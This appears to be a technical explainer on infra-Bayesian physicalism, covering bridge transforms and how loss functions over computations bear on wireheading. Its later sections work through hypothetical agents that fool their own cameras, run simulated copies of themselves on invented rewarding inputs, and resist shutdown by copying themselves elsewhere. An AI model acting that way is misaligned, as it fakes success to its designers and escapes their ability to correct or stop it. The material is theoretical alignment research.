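The conservative transform starts with the output of the liberal one and discards every weighting that could be raised without leaving the set, either by enlarging some α or by adding weight. It then applies every rule s to the remaining weightings, with the same deletions as before. Finally, it adds the averages, limits and smaller weightings that any belief has to contain. As a result, a program counts as running only if the hypothesis contains a reason why it must be running.

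For a blank screen and an unknown output, the liberal transform allows α = {0, 1} and the smaller sets {0} and {1}. The conservative transform allows only {0, 1}, so the program is definitely not running. With this transform, the agent that dislikes the program expects a loss of 0.2 if the screen is blank and 0.8 if it shows the output. The agent can prefer the blank screen, and the monotonicity principle no longer applies.

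Beliefs about α still have to obey a rule, which in Ogren's account is that a legitimate hypothesis about computations must leave a program's output uncertain unless that program is running. It follows, for example, that if a program has only two possible outputs, and its output determines whether a second program will run, then the first program must be running. Ogren proves that the conservative transform can produce every hypothesis that obeys the rule, including those in which certain programs aren't running.

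The drawback of the conservative transform is that learning something no longer just narrows the possibilities. Before the agent in front of the blank screen learns the program's output, the transform implies that the program is definitely not running. Once the agent is certain that the output is 0, α can only be {0}, so the transform implies that the program definitely is running. Under the liberal transform, it was possible from the start that the program was running.

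This reversal makes more sense given that the agent is part of the physical world. If it has learned the program's output, then something in its memory depends on that output, so the program's result is manifest in the world. Kosoy and Appel make a similar point when they ask whether there is an objective fact about which computations are realized. They think there may be, but they don't have a theorem showing that two physicalist agents would agree.

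Kosoy and Appel had expected that giving up compatibility with refinements would damage the agent's ability to learn. Kosoy still thinks monotonicity reflects a real limit on learning. An agent can find out that a program is running, but it can't become confident through experience that a program isn't running. With the conservative transform, that confidence has to come from the agent's prior beliefs.

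### How the agent compares policies

To choose a policy, the agent asks what its loss would be if its program G behaved in accordance with that policy. It applies the bridge transform to each of its hypotheses, ignores the physical states, and mixes the results according to the prior probability of each hypothesis. It then keeps only the weightings whose weight is entirely on pairs (y, α) consistent with the policy. The largest expected loss among these is the policy's score, and the agent picks the policy with the lowest score. In symbols, the score of policy π is

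L(π) = (Br ∩ ⊤Cπ)(L)

where Br is the mixed transform, Cπ is the set of pairs consistent with π, and ⊤Cπ is the set of all weightings confined to those pairs.

The order of the first two steps matters. Suppose a screen shows a program's output under one hypothesis and the opposite digit under another. The program is realized under both. If we mix the two hypotheses equally before applying the transform, and nothing in the physical state records which one is true, the screen is equally likely to show either digit whatever the output is. The distance between the distributions then falls to 0, and the program no longer has to be realized. The agent avoids this loss of information by transforming each hypothesis before mixing them.

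Suppose the lamp program is the agent's own, its two outputs are two possible actions, and it makes only one decision. The loss is 0.8 if the program isn't realized, 0.1 if it is realized with output 0, and 0.4 if it is realized with output 1. The policy of choosing 0 scores 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31, and the policy of choosing 1 scores 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52. The agent chooses 0 because it has the lower score.

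This procedure fails if the agent is certain what it will do. If every non-empty weighting put some weight on output 1, only the empty weighting would be consistent with choosing 0. Its expected loss is 0, so the agent would conclude that choosing 0, which it was certain not to do, was perfect. Kosoy and Appel's agents therefore need Knightian uncertainty about their own behaviour as well as about other programs.

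The last step is to define when a pair is consistent with a policy. Requiring G to follow the policy on every possible history causes a problem, because somebody might run the agent's program on false memories. For example, a simulation could start the diamond robot on its fiftieth turn, with a record of 49 turns that never took place. If the definition covered what the robot's program did in such simulations, the robot could never be sure that its own memories were true, and it couldn't learn from them.

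Kosoy and Appel's preferred definition makes the agent answerable for its action after a history only if two conditions hold:

- For every earlier point in the history, the universe really ran G on the history up to that point, and G really output the action that the history records.
- The history is consistent with the agent's computer having given correct results.

The simulation that starts on turn 50 fails the first condition because nobody ran the first 49 turns. A simulation in which the robot remembers smashing its camera also fails it if the robot's program would never have chosen to do that. The robot treats whatever its program does in these simulations as part of the environment, outside its control.

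Filan asked whether sleep or a general anaesthetic would break the chain. Kosoy replied that the continuity is logical, not physical, so the history is continuous if the agent's actions and observations resume where they stopped. The second condition has a similar purpose to the first. The agent can use its computer to investigate other programs, but it could learn nothing from the results if it had to allow for the computer being wrong.

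Kosoy and Appel call this definition tentative. The one result they had in its favour was that a policy's set of consistent pairs depends only on what the policy does after histories it could have produced, so its instructions for any other situation make no difference.

### What the proofs cover

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel prove that the bridge transform exists for every hypothesis, and that ignoring α in its output gives back the original hypothesis. The transform therefore adds beliefs about which programs run without altering any belief about physics. Applying the transform a second time, with α in place of the physical state, adds nothing. They also prove that adding physical detail does not change which programs are realized if the detail depends on programs only through the coarser description.

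Kosoy and Appel also consider worlds that do have a boundary between agent and environment. They translate a standard Cartesian problem into their framework and prove that each policy's score stays the same when the loss depends on the agent's own actions and observations. This still holds if the agent has a computer, provided that neither the computer nor the environment simulates the agent in situations that don't occur. Such simulations can change the scores, because a physicalist agent counts itself as present wherever its program runs.

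All of this assumes finite sets of programs and physical states and a fixed number of turns. Some of it changes in the infinite case. For example, a small change to a hypothesis changes its bridge transform only slightly when the sets are finite, but with infinitely many physical states, a small change can switch a program from realized to unrealized. Kosoy has since proposed a mathematical structure for infinite sets of programs.

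There is also no obvious physicalist version of AIXI. Kosoy and Appel define an agent's intelligence as the negative logarithm of the probability that a policy drawn at random from some baseline would do at least as well. If one random policy in 1,024 would do at least as well as the agent, the agent scores 10 in base 2. No agent can have an infinite score, so there is no perfect agent to define. Kosoy and Appel expected that agents with arbitrarily high scores exist when the number of turns is unlimited, but had not proved it.

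The most important gap in the theory is its missing connection to learning theory. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* contains no regret bounds, which would limit how much an agent loses by not knowing the truth at the start. Kosoy told Filan that simple ones should be provable. For example, if an agent can find out which universe it is in by running an experiment without losing anything, it should do as well as if it had known all along. But in 2025, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* still described the missing connection as the biggest hole in the theory. Some older results will also need to be rechecked, because several proofs in an application of IBP to quantum mechanics rely on the monotonicity principle.

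Kosoy, who now calls the theory "formal computational realism", has also proposed a definition of learning for such an agent. The agent has a simulator that runs computations, a learner that chooses which computations to run and writes a program, and a controller that runs this program in the outside world. Kosoy argues that an agent can't in general learn which physical hypothesis is true, because some experiments have irreversible results. But it can learn facts about programs by running them. The agent satisfies the definition if its loss, averaged over training periods of up to N steps, exceeds the loss of the best available policy by an amount that shrinks towards zero as N grows.

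This sets a standard for an algorithm to meet but doesn't prove that any algorithm meets it. The standard also requires an exception to the rest of the theory. The agent has to ignore the side effects of the computations in its simulator, including their direct contribution to its loss, because otherwise it couldn't experiment freely.

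## Loss functions over computations and the case that they remove the incentive

The bridge transform gives an agent beliefs about which programs its universe runs. To choose between policies, the agent also needs a loss function. In IBP this function takes a pair (y, α), where y gives the output of every program and α describes what the physical world determines about those outputs. It does not take observations as input. A false observation may still lower the loss, depending on how the designer constructs the function, and Kosoy and Appel give a method for constructing it when the goal concerns things the agent can't see.

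### Why value computations

Kosoy and Appel object to defining the loss over physical states because each hypothesis has its own set of them, Φ. In their example, an agent that wants paperclips might do better to model the universe as quantum fields, and a description of quantum fields doesn't mention paperclips. A designer could add to every hypothesis a map from its physical states to a fixed vocabulary that includes paperclips. But such a map is another bridge rule, like the rules that translate a wavefunction into pixel values, and it has the same faults. It makes hypotheses longer, and it shortens the description of strange exceptions. For example, once a hypothesis includes a way to recognise paperclips, it takes few extra bits to add that a constant of physics doubles when all the paperclips are red.

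Kosoy and Appel therefore attach value to the computations that physics realizes. Kosoy defended this view to Filan by asking whether someone who likes trees and happy people should care that the universe is made of strings and not quarks. If they shouldn't, they must value something other than the underlying material. Filan also asked whether an agent could want chairs if physics turned out to be classical and sofas if it turned out to be quantum. Kosoy replied that in some sense it couldn't, because the loss doesn't depend on how physics implements a computation.

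To build an agent that wants a particular kind of object, such as diamonds, the designer chooses a model of physics that can define the object. The agent then wants the universe to run this model's computations with the object in them. Kosoy suggested that a program could also represent another person, or a society and the interactions between its members. She and Appel think human preferences are not very different from a preference for diamonds, and imagine a loss function defined by a "theory of people" implicit in our brains.

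This gives every physicalist agent's loss function the same domain, whatever sensors the agent has. Suppose one robot looks at diamonds through a camera and another weighs them. A function of pixels can't score a weight, so if the robots' objectives are defined over sensory input, they can't strictly have the same objective. Ogren argues that this makes it hard even to define when two Cartesian agents want the same thing. The definition is trivial for physicalist agents, whose loss functions are either the same or different. Kosoy and Appel expect the common domain to make it easier to transfer a loss function from a human to an AI with different senses. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's overview of her research programme, describes a proposal called Physicalist Superimitation, which uses IBP to try to learn a user's values and act on them.

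### A loss that depends on hidden states

Definition 3.2 of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* covers goals that depend on states the agent can't observe. The designer supplies four things:

- a set of states, each describing the part of the world that matters
- a transition program T, which takes a state, an action by the agent and an action by "nature", and outputs the next state
- an observation rule E, which gives what the agent would observe in each state
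- a loss L for every complete history of actions, observations and states

Each turn of a history records the agent's action, nature's action, an observation and a state. Nature's action represents whatever the transition program does not determine, such as the weather.

The physical world doesn't come with a record of these states, so the definition tests every history that could describe it. Given y and α, a history is admissible if it meets three conditions:

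1. The agent experienced the visible part. The universe ran the agent's program at every stage of the recorded actions and observations, and the program output the recorded actions.
2. Each observation is the one that E gives for the state recorded with it.
3. For each step from one state to the next, T outputs the recorded next state in every computational universe in α.

The third condition requires the universe to realize each step of T. It isn't enough that T would give the right output if somebody ran it.

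The loss is then

loss(y, α) = the minimum, over admissible histories, of the maximum of L over all ways to complete the history.

If an admissible history reaches the last turn, the inner maximum is L because there is nothing left to complete. If it stops earlier, the agent gets the loss of the worst possible continuation, which doesn't have to obey T or E. If several histories are admissible, the agent gets the lowest of their losses. Extending a history never increases its worst-case loss, because a longer history has fewer possible continuations.

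### The robot and the picture

Kosoy and Appel don't apply this definition to tampering, so the calculation below uses their formula but is not one of their results. Suppose the diamond robot first looks at its empty tray, and on its second turn either works or holds up the picture of ten diamonds. For now, nature does nothing. The robot's loss is 1 minus a tenth of the number of diamonds on the tray at the end.

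In the first version, a state records both the number of diamonds on the tray and whether the picture is in front of the camera. The observation rule takes the picture into account, so it gives an image of ten diamonds whenever the picture is up. If the robot holds up the picture, it sees ten diamonds, and we can test some possible states against that image:

| State after the second turn | Would the camera show ten? | Does T lead to this state? |
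|---|---|---|
| Ten diamonds, no picture | Yes | No |
| No diamonds, no picture | No | No |
| No diamonds, picture up | Yes | Yes |

Only the last state passes both tests, and its loss is 1. If the robot works, the camera shows six diamonds, T leads to a state with six diamonds, and the loss is only 0.4, so the robot chooses to work.

In the second version, the designer forgot about pictures. A state records only the number of diamonds, and under the observation rule, the camera shows whatever is on the tray. When the robot holds up the picture, the second condition requires a state with ten diamonds. But T starts from an empty tray and a robot that isn't making anything, so it outputs an empty tray. No state satisfies both conditions, so the longest admissible history stops just after the robot decides to hold up the picture, before it sees the result. The worst completion of this history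 leaves no diamonds on the tray, so the loss is again 1. Working still gives 0.4, so the robot works here too, even though the designer's rule for interpreting the camera was wrong.

This second result is more surprising. A sensory objective with the same mistaken rule would count ten diamonds, but this objective also requires the imagined diamonds to have a history, and physics hasn't computed one that produces them.

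The protection has a drawback, because the definition treats accidental mismatches the same way. Suppose the robot makes six diamonds but one hides another from the camera, which shows five. If the designer's observation rule doesn't allow for this, the history breaks off and the robot gets a loss of 1 despite its six diamonds. The robot therefore has a strong reason to keep its camera working as the designer assumed. But if a visitor hangs a picture over the lens, the history breaks off whatever the robot does afterwards, and the robot has no further reason to make diamonds.

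The definition also depends on the transition program T being hard to predict. Suppose nature could deliver ten diamonds but doesn't, and the robot holds up its picture. A history in which the diamonds arrived would match the camera image, and T would output ten diamonds if run with a delivery as input. The third condition excludes this history only if the physical world doesn't determine that output. In the workshop, nothing depends on what a delivery would have done, so the condition excludes the history, provided that nothing else runs T on the same input.

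However, the bridge transform always counts a computation as realized if the agent already knows its result. If T is so simple that the robot knows all its outputs in advance, the imaginary delivery passes the third condition. Holding up the picture would then give a loss of 0, and the robot would prefer it to working. A realistic simulation of a workshop would be far too complicated for the robot to know its outputs in advance, but the protection still requires Knightian uncertainty about the program that defines success.

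The start of the history leaves a smaller gap, because the first state has no predecessor and only the observation constrains it. If the picture were already up when the robot first looked, a history that began with ten real diamonds would be admissible. The robot would get credit for them if the history ended there. If the history continued, the later states of the imaginary diamonds would also have to follow from the physics. The designer could avoid the problem by specifying the starting state.

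The first condition ends the history when the universe stops running the agent's program. For the bodyguard robot from *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, this happens when the bullet destroys it. The worst continuation is one in which the person dies anyway, so the robot gets no credit for the rescue, much as it got none under an instrumental reward.

Kosoy and Appel also describe versions that leave the agent out of the states and transitions. The agent's decisions then affect the loss only by influencing which transitions physics computes. For diamonds, they suggest adapting the loss they define for cellular automata, simple grid worlds that evolve by fixed rules. Under that loss, a history needs no observations. A bodyguard with such a loss could value a rescue it didn't survive. A picture held up to a camera would have no direct role in the diamond robot's score.

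### What the agent expects tampering to do

The definition gives the loss for a particular y and α, but the robot has only beliefs about them. If it believed that covering its camera would fill the tray with diamonds, it would cover the camera, and no change to the loss function would prevent this. IBP's second protection comes from how the agent forms its beliefs.

A Cartesian agent needs few extra bits to describe a hypothesis in which ordinary physics holds until all the pixels go black and then changes. If it needs 20 extra bits, and each bit halves the hypothesis's weight, this hypothesis has about a millionth of the weight of ordinary physics. Nothing the agent sees before the pixels go black can reduce this ratio, because both hypotheses make the same predictions until then.

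A physicalist agent has to describe the camera in terms of physics, and Kosoy and Appel estimate that the exception would then add about as many bits as the agent's source code contains. For a program a million bits long, physics with the exception would have 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ of the weight of ordinary physics.

A robot that expects 0.6 from working would not normally give that up for a one-in-a-million chance. But there are many simple patterns of pixels, and many things that might follow each one. The robot can dismiss some of these possibilities by experiment, for example by putting a towel over the camera and taking it off again. It can't safely test what happens after it permanently destroys the camera, so it has to rely more on its initial beliefs about irreversible changes to its inputs, where mistakes are hardest to correct.

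Under model-based utility, a robot that learns a model of its camera may prefer the rule "the camera shows what is on the tray" to a longer rule with an exception for pictures. A physicalist hypothesis doesn't need the exception, because light from a picture enters the lens in the same way as light from a diamond. The mistaken rule would need an extra law of physics that made diamonds appear whenever the camera showed them. A preference for short hypotheses therefore discourages the robot from mistaking pictures for diamonds here, although it encourages that mistake under model-based utility. A physicalist robot could still mistake a good picture for real diamonds if it didn't know the picture was there.

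Kosoy and Appel consider the reply that bridge rules may add little to the difficulty of learning. If the rules take a kilobyte to write down, an ideal predictor should learn them after about a kilobyte's worth of mistakes. They answer that complexity can slow practical learning algorithms far more than this. Their example is an agent that has to guess a password and learns only whether each guess was right. The time needed grows exponentially with the password's length, so a 20-bit password could require about a million attempts.

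Kosoy also conceded to Filan that some Cartesian agents might discover physicalism. To do so, an agent would need a hypothesis that includes its own source code. AIXI can't form one because it isn't computable and so has no finite program, but an agent with access to a computer might be able to run a short version of itself. This would reduce the problems of starting with a Cartesian view, although Kosoy thought starting as a physicalist would still have advantages.

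The size of the advantage depends on the prior, and *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* doesn't specify one. Kosoy and Appel list finding a natural simplicity prior for physicalist hypotheses as future work. In the interview, Kosoy suggested adapting Solomonoff's method by replacing ordinary programs with programs that can consult an "oracle", whose answers supply the Knightian uncertainty.

### What Kosoy, Appel and Ogren claim

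Kosoy and Appel list "naturally incorporating utility functions that depend on unobservables" as a benefit of their theory. Kosoy told Filan that in the Cartesian framework, by contrast, "you can only assign rewards or losses to things that you observe". She gave the example of caring about a person's suffering without seeing the person. In *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Ogren writes that IBP "solves the problem of unobserved rewards automatically".

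None of these statements is an explicit claim that IBP prevents wireheading. By contrast, Everitt and colleagues explicitly look for design principles that prevent an agent from having an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward.

The claim about unobserved rewards is also weaker than a claim about tampering. IBP lets a designer choose a loss function that depends on diamonds the robot doesn't see, but the designer can still choose one that depends on what the robot does see. A loss function over computations can reward the robot for receiving an image of ten diamonds, because whether the universe runs the robot's program with that image as input is also a fact about computations.

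Kosoy's remark about the Cartesian framework is too strong if read as covering every Cartesian agent. Hibbard's agents are Cartesian and value hidden variables. Kosoy's own *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* also replaces rewards that depend on the observation history. Ogren acknowledges substantial progress on unobserved rewards for Cartesian agents, but argues that these agents' reward functions still ultimately depend on their own actions and observations.

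### Comparison with model-based utility

Hibbard's agent and an agent with a well-chosen loss over computations would ignore the picture for much the same reason. Both treat the camera image only as evidence about the tray. IBP therefore adds little to model-based utility as protection against this simple form of input tampering.

IBP adds a fixed domain for the agent's values. Hibbard's agent may have to find a new match for "diamond" when its model changes, for example from basic objects to atoms. In IBP, the new hypothesis has a new Φ, and the bridge transform determines which steps of the designer's transition program that hypothesis realizes, while the loss function stays the same.

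Everitt and colleagues found that an agent has an incentive to resist improvements to its predictive model if its reward program might misread the improved model. A loss over computations should also remove this incentive, because it doesn't read the model's internal variables. The agent therefore doesn't have this reason to keep an outdated theory of physics.

In exchange, the designer has to supply much more at the start. Hibbard's designer could show the robot photographs of diamonds and rely on an algorithm to find the matching variable. Kosoy and Appel's designer has to write a program for a theory of physics and define "diamond" within it. They suggest the theory could be classical physics, with diamonds defined by their physical and chemical properties, or a simple form of quantum mechanics, with diamonds defined by their molecular structure. The two definitions might agree in our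 universe but not in others. Kosoy and Appel think neither is the single right choice, because it is a matter of definition. The designer would also have to decide in advance whether a very thin film of diamond counts.

Some of the problem of matching "diamond" to the world remains, because the world has to realize the designer's program. Suppose the program simulates classical physics exactly, but the world is quantum. The tray could then hold objects that any jeweller would call diamonds, even though nothing in the world depended on the exact output of the classical program. A history containing diamonds would not be admissible, and the robot would do no better by working than by holding up the picture. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that the computations a hypothesis realizes may not include the ones relevant to diamonds.

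A less detailed program, which predicted only what classical and quantum physics agree on, would have a better chance of being realized. Somebody would still have to find the right level of detail, and many theories at that level would involve chance. Kosoy and Appel left how to define the loss for such theories as an open problem.

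## Physicalist agents that value their own experience

A universe can run an agent's own program, so a loss over computations can depend only on which histories the universe runs that program on. Kosoy and Appel call an agent with such a loss "selfish". A selfish agent can hold fully physicalist beliefs, which give its camera no special role, and still care only about what the camera shows.

### The best-off copy

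Definition 3.1 of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* builds the selfish loss from an ordinary loss L, which assigns a number to every complete history of actions and observations. It uses the same formula as the loss over hidden states, but leaves out the states, the observation rule and the transition program. The only histories that count are those the agent has experienced, meaning that the universe ran its program at every stage:

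loss(y, α) = the minimum, over experienced histories, of the maximum of L over all ways to complete the history.

The minimum matters when the universe runs the agent's program in several places. Suppose the diamond robot can receive 100 rewards, L is 1 minus their average, and there are three copies of the robot:

| Copy | Rewards | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 on all 100 turns | 0.4 |
| B | 1 on 30 turns, then the program stops | 0.7 |
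| C | 1 on all 100 turns | 0 |

The overall loss is 0, because only the best-off copy counts. Without copy C it would be 0.4. Copy B does badly despite its perfect rewards because the formula fills its missing 70 turns with the worst possible continuation.

### The delusion box in a physicalist world

Kosoy and Appel describe an ordinary Cartesian problem with a causal law, W. For each policy, W gives a probability distribution over complete histories, or a set of such distributions if the agent has Knightian uncertainty about its environment. "Causal" means that each observation depends only on what the agent has done so far, not on what it would have done in other situations.

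To turn W into a physicalist hypothesis Θ_W, they treat the complete history as the physical state and give the agent complete Knightian uncertainty about its own program's outputs. Corollary 4.3 states that, for every policy π,

(Br(Θ_W) ∩ ⊤Cπ)(selfish loss) = W(π; L).

The left side is the physicalist agent's score for π, ignoring the physical states. The right side is the ordinary expected loss of π.

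A two-turn example shows why the two sides agree. With two actions and two observations, the possible inputs to the robot's program are the empty history at the start and four histories one turn long. These five inputs allow 2⁵ = 32 policies. Suppose the robot holds up its picture, sees ten diamonds and keeps the picture up. This run fixes the program's output on two of the five inputs, so α contains the eight policies that match the run on those two. These policies differ from one another on the other three inputs, so the robot has experienced only the history that took place. That history is complete, and its selfish loss is L.

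Kosoy and Appel don't apply this result to the delusion box, so the following argument is an inference from their corollary and Ring and Orseau's model. The box fits into a causal law, because what the agent sees depends only on the inner environment and the actions taken so far. The theory needs a finite list of actions, but two programs for the box are enough: one passes every observation on unchanged, and the other sets the reward to 1. Let L be 1 minus the average reward. By the corollary,

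score of π = 1 − expected average reward under π.

The policies with the lowest score are exactly those with the highest expected reward. A selfish physicalist agent therefore uses the delusion box exactly when a reward maximiser with the same beliefs and number of turns would.

This conclusion doesn't depend on Ring and Orseau's argument that a reward maximiser will use the box, because whatever the reward maximiser does, the selfish agent has the same reasons to do it.

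If the agent is unsure whether the box exists, it transforms its hypotheses separately and mixes the results. Weights can't be negative, so a mixture is consistent with a policy only if each of its parts is. The policy's score is then the average of its scores in the two worlds, weighted by the worlds' prior probabilities. For example, suppose the robot thinks the picture has a 0.7 probability of fooling its camera, and expects no reward if the picture fails. The expected loss is 0.4 for working and 0.3 for holding up the picture, so the robot holds up the picture.

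The same argument applies to other sensory objectives, because L can be any non-negative function of actions and observations. A physicalist goal-seeker would also use the box, but a physicalist knowledge-seeker with ρ(h) as its loss would avoid it.

Physicalist beliefs don't help prevent wireheading in an agent that values its own experience. Kosoy and Appel observe that, for selfish agents, their framework amounts to a Cartesian one with a peculiar prior. That prior might even make it easier for the agent to discover how to tamper with its senses, because a robot that understands how light enters its lens also understands what a picture held in front of the lens would do.

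### What the equivalence assumes

The corollary's technical conditions include a fixed number of turns, an agent that doesn't know in advance what it will do, and a loss that is never negative. The last condition is needed because every belief includes the empty weighting, which gives an expected loss of 0. If L were minus the reward, this 0 would be the worst case for every policy, and the agent would have no preference among them.

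The most important condition is that no computer simulates the agent on histories that don't occur. In Corollary 4.3, any computer the agent has can run only the agent's own program, and only on histories that took place. Corollary 4.5 allows a general computer if the other programs it runs have no connection to the agent's choices. The robot could use such a computer for arithmetic or weather simulation without affecting the result.

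Ring and Orseau's full model doesn't guarantee this condition, because their box runs whatever program the agent sends, which could include a copy of the agent. Limiting the box to two simple programs rules this out. In the second half of their paper, the environment can read the agent's code and might also run it, so the equivalence may fail there.

### Running copies on pleasant inputs

Without this condition, the agent has another way to lower its loss. The diamond robot can leave its camera alone and use its computer to run a copy of its own program on invented images of ten diamonds, each with a reward of 1. If the copy completes all 100 turns, the loss is 0. One copy is enough because the loss depends only on the best-off copy. The robot has to simulate only the signals that its program would receive, not the diamonds themselves.

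This is wireheading by the designer's standard, because the measured loss falls and no diamonds get made. But it involves no delusion by the robot's own standard, since the robot wants its program to run on pleasant histories and the program does run on them. Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives a human example. If α settles how a program describing all of a person's neurons responds to the exact sensory inputs of a kiss in a thunderstorm, then according to α that person has been kissed in a thunderstorm, whatever produced the inputs.

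Self-simulation can be more tempting than the delusion box. A robot that holds up a picture stops making diamonds, so it loses that output if the picture fails. But if its computer can run the copy while its arms keep working, a failed simulation doesn't reduce its diamond output. With a 0.7 chance that the simulation succeeds, the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, compared with 0.3 for the picture. The robot would start the simulation however small its chance of success.

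The copy doesn't have to start from the first turn either. The definition requires the universe to have run every earlier stage of the copy's history, but the robot in the workshop may already have run those stages itself. If it has worked for 50 turns at a reward of 0.6, it can run a copy that continues from there with 50 rewards of 1. The average reward is then 0.8 and the loss is 0.2. A copy that starts from the first turn has a lower loss but takes more computing.

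Self-simulation also defeats objectives that resist the delusion box. Suppose L is low only if the history records honest work followed by ten diamonds, as Dewey's proposal allows. Holding up a picture doesn't satisfy this L, because the history records that the robot did so. A simulated history needn't contain any record of the deception. The copy runs the same program as the robot, so it will act differently only if it sees something different. The robot could therefore follow this policy:

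- Look at the tray on the first turn.
- If the tray is empty, run a simulation in which it holds one diamond.
- If the tray holds one diamond, work.

The real robot sees an empty tray and starts the simulation. The copy sees one diamond and works, and the simulation shows it a growing pile, so its history contains only work and success. The knowledge-seeker loses its resistance in a similar way. If it runs a copy of itself on random static, the copy's history fits very few environments, so ρ(h) is tiny.

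Kosoy and Appel recognise that a selfish agent can incur the loss assigned to a situation that exists only in a simulation. They discuss this for environments where a predictor simulates the agent to find out what it would do. One of their suggestions is a loss that counts only copies of the agent in "baseline reality". If a designer could define that term, such a loss would remove the agent's incentive to simulate itself, but not its incentive to use the delusion box, because the robot behind the picture is in baseline reality.

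Replacing the minimum with a sum over copies would probably make matters worse, because the agent would gain by running as many perfect copies as it could instead of stopping at one.

The minimum also makes the agent's choices irrelevant in some worlds. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), Kosoy explains that a physicalist agent can more or less ignore a world that doesn't contain it. The selfish agent can also ignore a world that is certain to contain a copy with a perfect history, since the loss there is 0 whatever it does. Suppose the designers had tested the finished robot in a simulator that gave full reward on every turn, regardless of the robot's actions. If the robot were sure of this, it would be indifferent between working, holding up a picture and doing nothing.

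### The end of the program

The selfish loss fills any missing turns with the worst possible continuation, so the end of the agent's program is at least as bad as anything that could have happened next. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get a selfish agent to shut down. They consider the details of Definition 3.1 somewhat arbitrary, but any selfish loss must have this feature to satisfy the monotonicity principle. Suppose an agent can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. The principle requires that having neither experience is never better than having one of them, even if the agent hates red rooms.

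The selfish physicalist agent resembles the survival agent, which values only keeping its original program. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker would accept a replacement program that kept its reward at 1. The selfish physicalist agent has no such reason to accept one, because if a program that makes different choices takes over the robot's body, that program's rewards don't count, however high they are.

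However, the selfish agent will sometimes choose to stop early. Suppose it can have either 100 turns with a reward of 0.2 per turn, or 30 turns with a reward of 1 per turn, after which its program stops. The long run has a loss of 0.8 and the short run a loss of 0.7, so it chooses the short run, while a survival agent would choose the long one.

The selfish agent also doesn't care where its program runs. It could let its body be destroyed if a copy elsewhere continued its history, so it could resist shutdown by copying itself to another computer. Once a simulated copy has completed a perfect history, the agent no longer has a reason to resist. The loss is already 0, and since α covers the whole history of the universe, no later event can increase it.

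Ogren's conservative bridge transform drops the monotonicity principle, so a designer could write a selfish loss that treats shutdown as neutral. But this wouldn't remove the incentive to use the delusion box, because such a loss could still reward pleasant inputs. For the loss in Definition 3.1, each policy gets the same score under both transforms. This loss never falls when fewer computations are realized, so its worst case occurs among the weightings in which α is as large as possible, and the conservative transform keeps those weightings.

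### Changing only the valued computation

We can now compare two physicalist robots that have the same beliefs and choose policies by the same rule. One has the selfish loss, and the other has the loss over hidden states, with a transition program that describes the workshop. If both know that the picture will fool the camera, they assign these losses:

| Action | Selfish loss | Loss over hidden states |
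|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Hold up the picture | 0 | 1 |
| Stop work and run a copy on invented images | 0 | 1 |

The loss over hidden states also requires the universe to run the steps by which the workshop's tray fills with diamonds. Feeding invented images to the robot's program doesn't run those steps, so it doesn't achieve a low loss. A computer could run the steps too, but whether simulated diamonds count is a separate question.

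The protection therefore comes from valuing a computation other than the agent's processing of its own inputs. A loss defined over computations isn't enough to protect an agent, because the selfish robot has one too. It also isn't necessary, because Hibbard's Cartesian agents avoid the box by valuing hidden variables.

A loss can also combine both kinds of value, with weight w on the selfish loss and 1 − w on the loss over hidden states. Working has a loss of 0.4 under both, so its combined loss is also 0.4. Holding up the picture has a combined loss of 1 − w, so the robot does it only if w is greater than 0.6. If the robot can run a copy of itself while it works, it will do so for any w above 0, but it will also keep making diamonds as long as w is below 1.

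## Whether simulating the valued process counts as achieving it

An agent with a loss over hidden states gains nothing from a picture of diamonds, or from feeding invented images to a copy of itself. But it could simulate the physics of a workshop whose tray fills with diamonds. Whether this lowers its loss is easier to see in a world where we can follow every step, such as Conway's Game of Life. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* gives a loss for an agent that wants gliders in that world.

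### A loss for gliders

The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, takes place on an endless grid of square cells, each either live or dead. On each turn, a live cell stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its neighbours are live. These rules and the starting pattern determine everything that follows. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears every four turns, shifted one cell diagonally.

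Definition 3.3 covers any cellular automaton, including Life. For each number of turns t, the designer supplies a program Tₜ that takes a block of cells and outputs the state of the central cell t turns later. In Life, that state depends on a block 2t + 1 cells wide. The designer also supplies a loss L for every complete history of the grid.

A partial history gives the states of a finite set of cells at particular turns. It is admissible if it meets two conditions:

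1. For every cell it includes, it also includes all the earlier cells that could have affected that one.
2. Whenever it includes a cell and the earlier block that determined it, the matching program outputs that cell's state in every computational universe in α.

The agent's loss is then

loss(α) = the minimum, over admissible partial histories, of the maximum of L over all ways to fill in the rest of the grid.

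This has the same form as the loss over hidden states, but without any actions or observations. The agent can affect the loss only by influencing which programs the universe runs.

### Lamps, paint and a computer

Suppose an agent has a large board of lamps that follow Life's rules. The numbers here are invented and don't come from Kosoy and Appel. The designer counts the gliders in a square 100 cells wide after 1,000 turns. The starting cells that can affect this square form a block 2,100 cells wide, and the gliders count only if that block contained no gliders at the start. L is 1 − n/10, where n is the number of gliders that count, capped at ten.

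Nobody can tell how many gliders a messy starting pattern will leave just by looking at it, so the agent has to try patterns out. The lamps are slow, and the best pattern it can find with them leaves six gliders. Its computer is much faster and can find one that leaves ten. The agent could also paint a picture of a board with ten gliders.

| Action | Gliders on the best board the universe runs | Loss |
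|---|---|---|
| Try patterns on the lamps | 6 | 0.4 |
| Paint ten gliders | no board run | 1 |
| Try patterns on the lamps and paint ten gliders | 6 | 0.4 |
| Search for patterns on the computer | 10 | 0 |

The painting makes no difference because it doesn't depend on what the Life programs output. If T₁₀₀₀ had given different outputs for the starting pattern, the paint would still be in the same places. α therefore contains universes with different outputs, and the second condition fails. It fails even if the agent guesses correctly and paints the board that some starting pattern leads to. If the agent first worked out the board by hand, that calculation, not the paint, would reduce the loss to 0.

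The computer's memory, by contrast, would hold different bits if the outputs were different, so the board counts even if the monitor is off and nobody sees the gliders. The agent therefore searches on the computer and leaves the lamps off.

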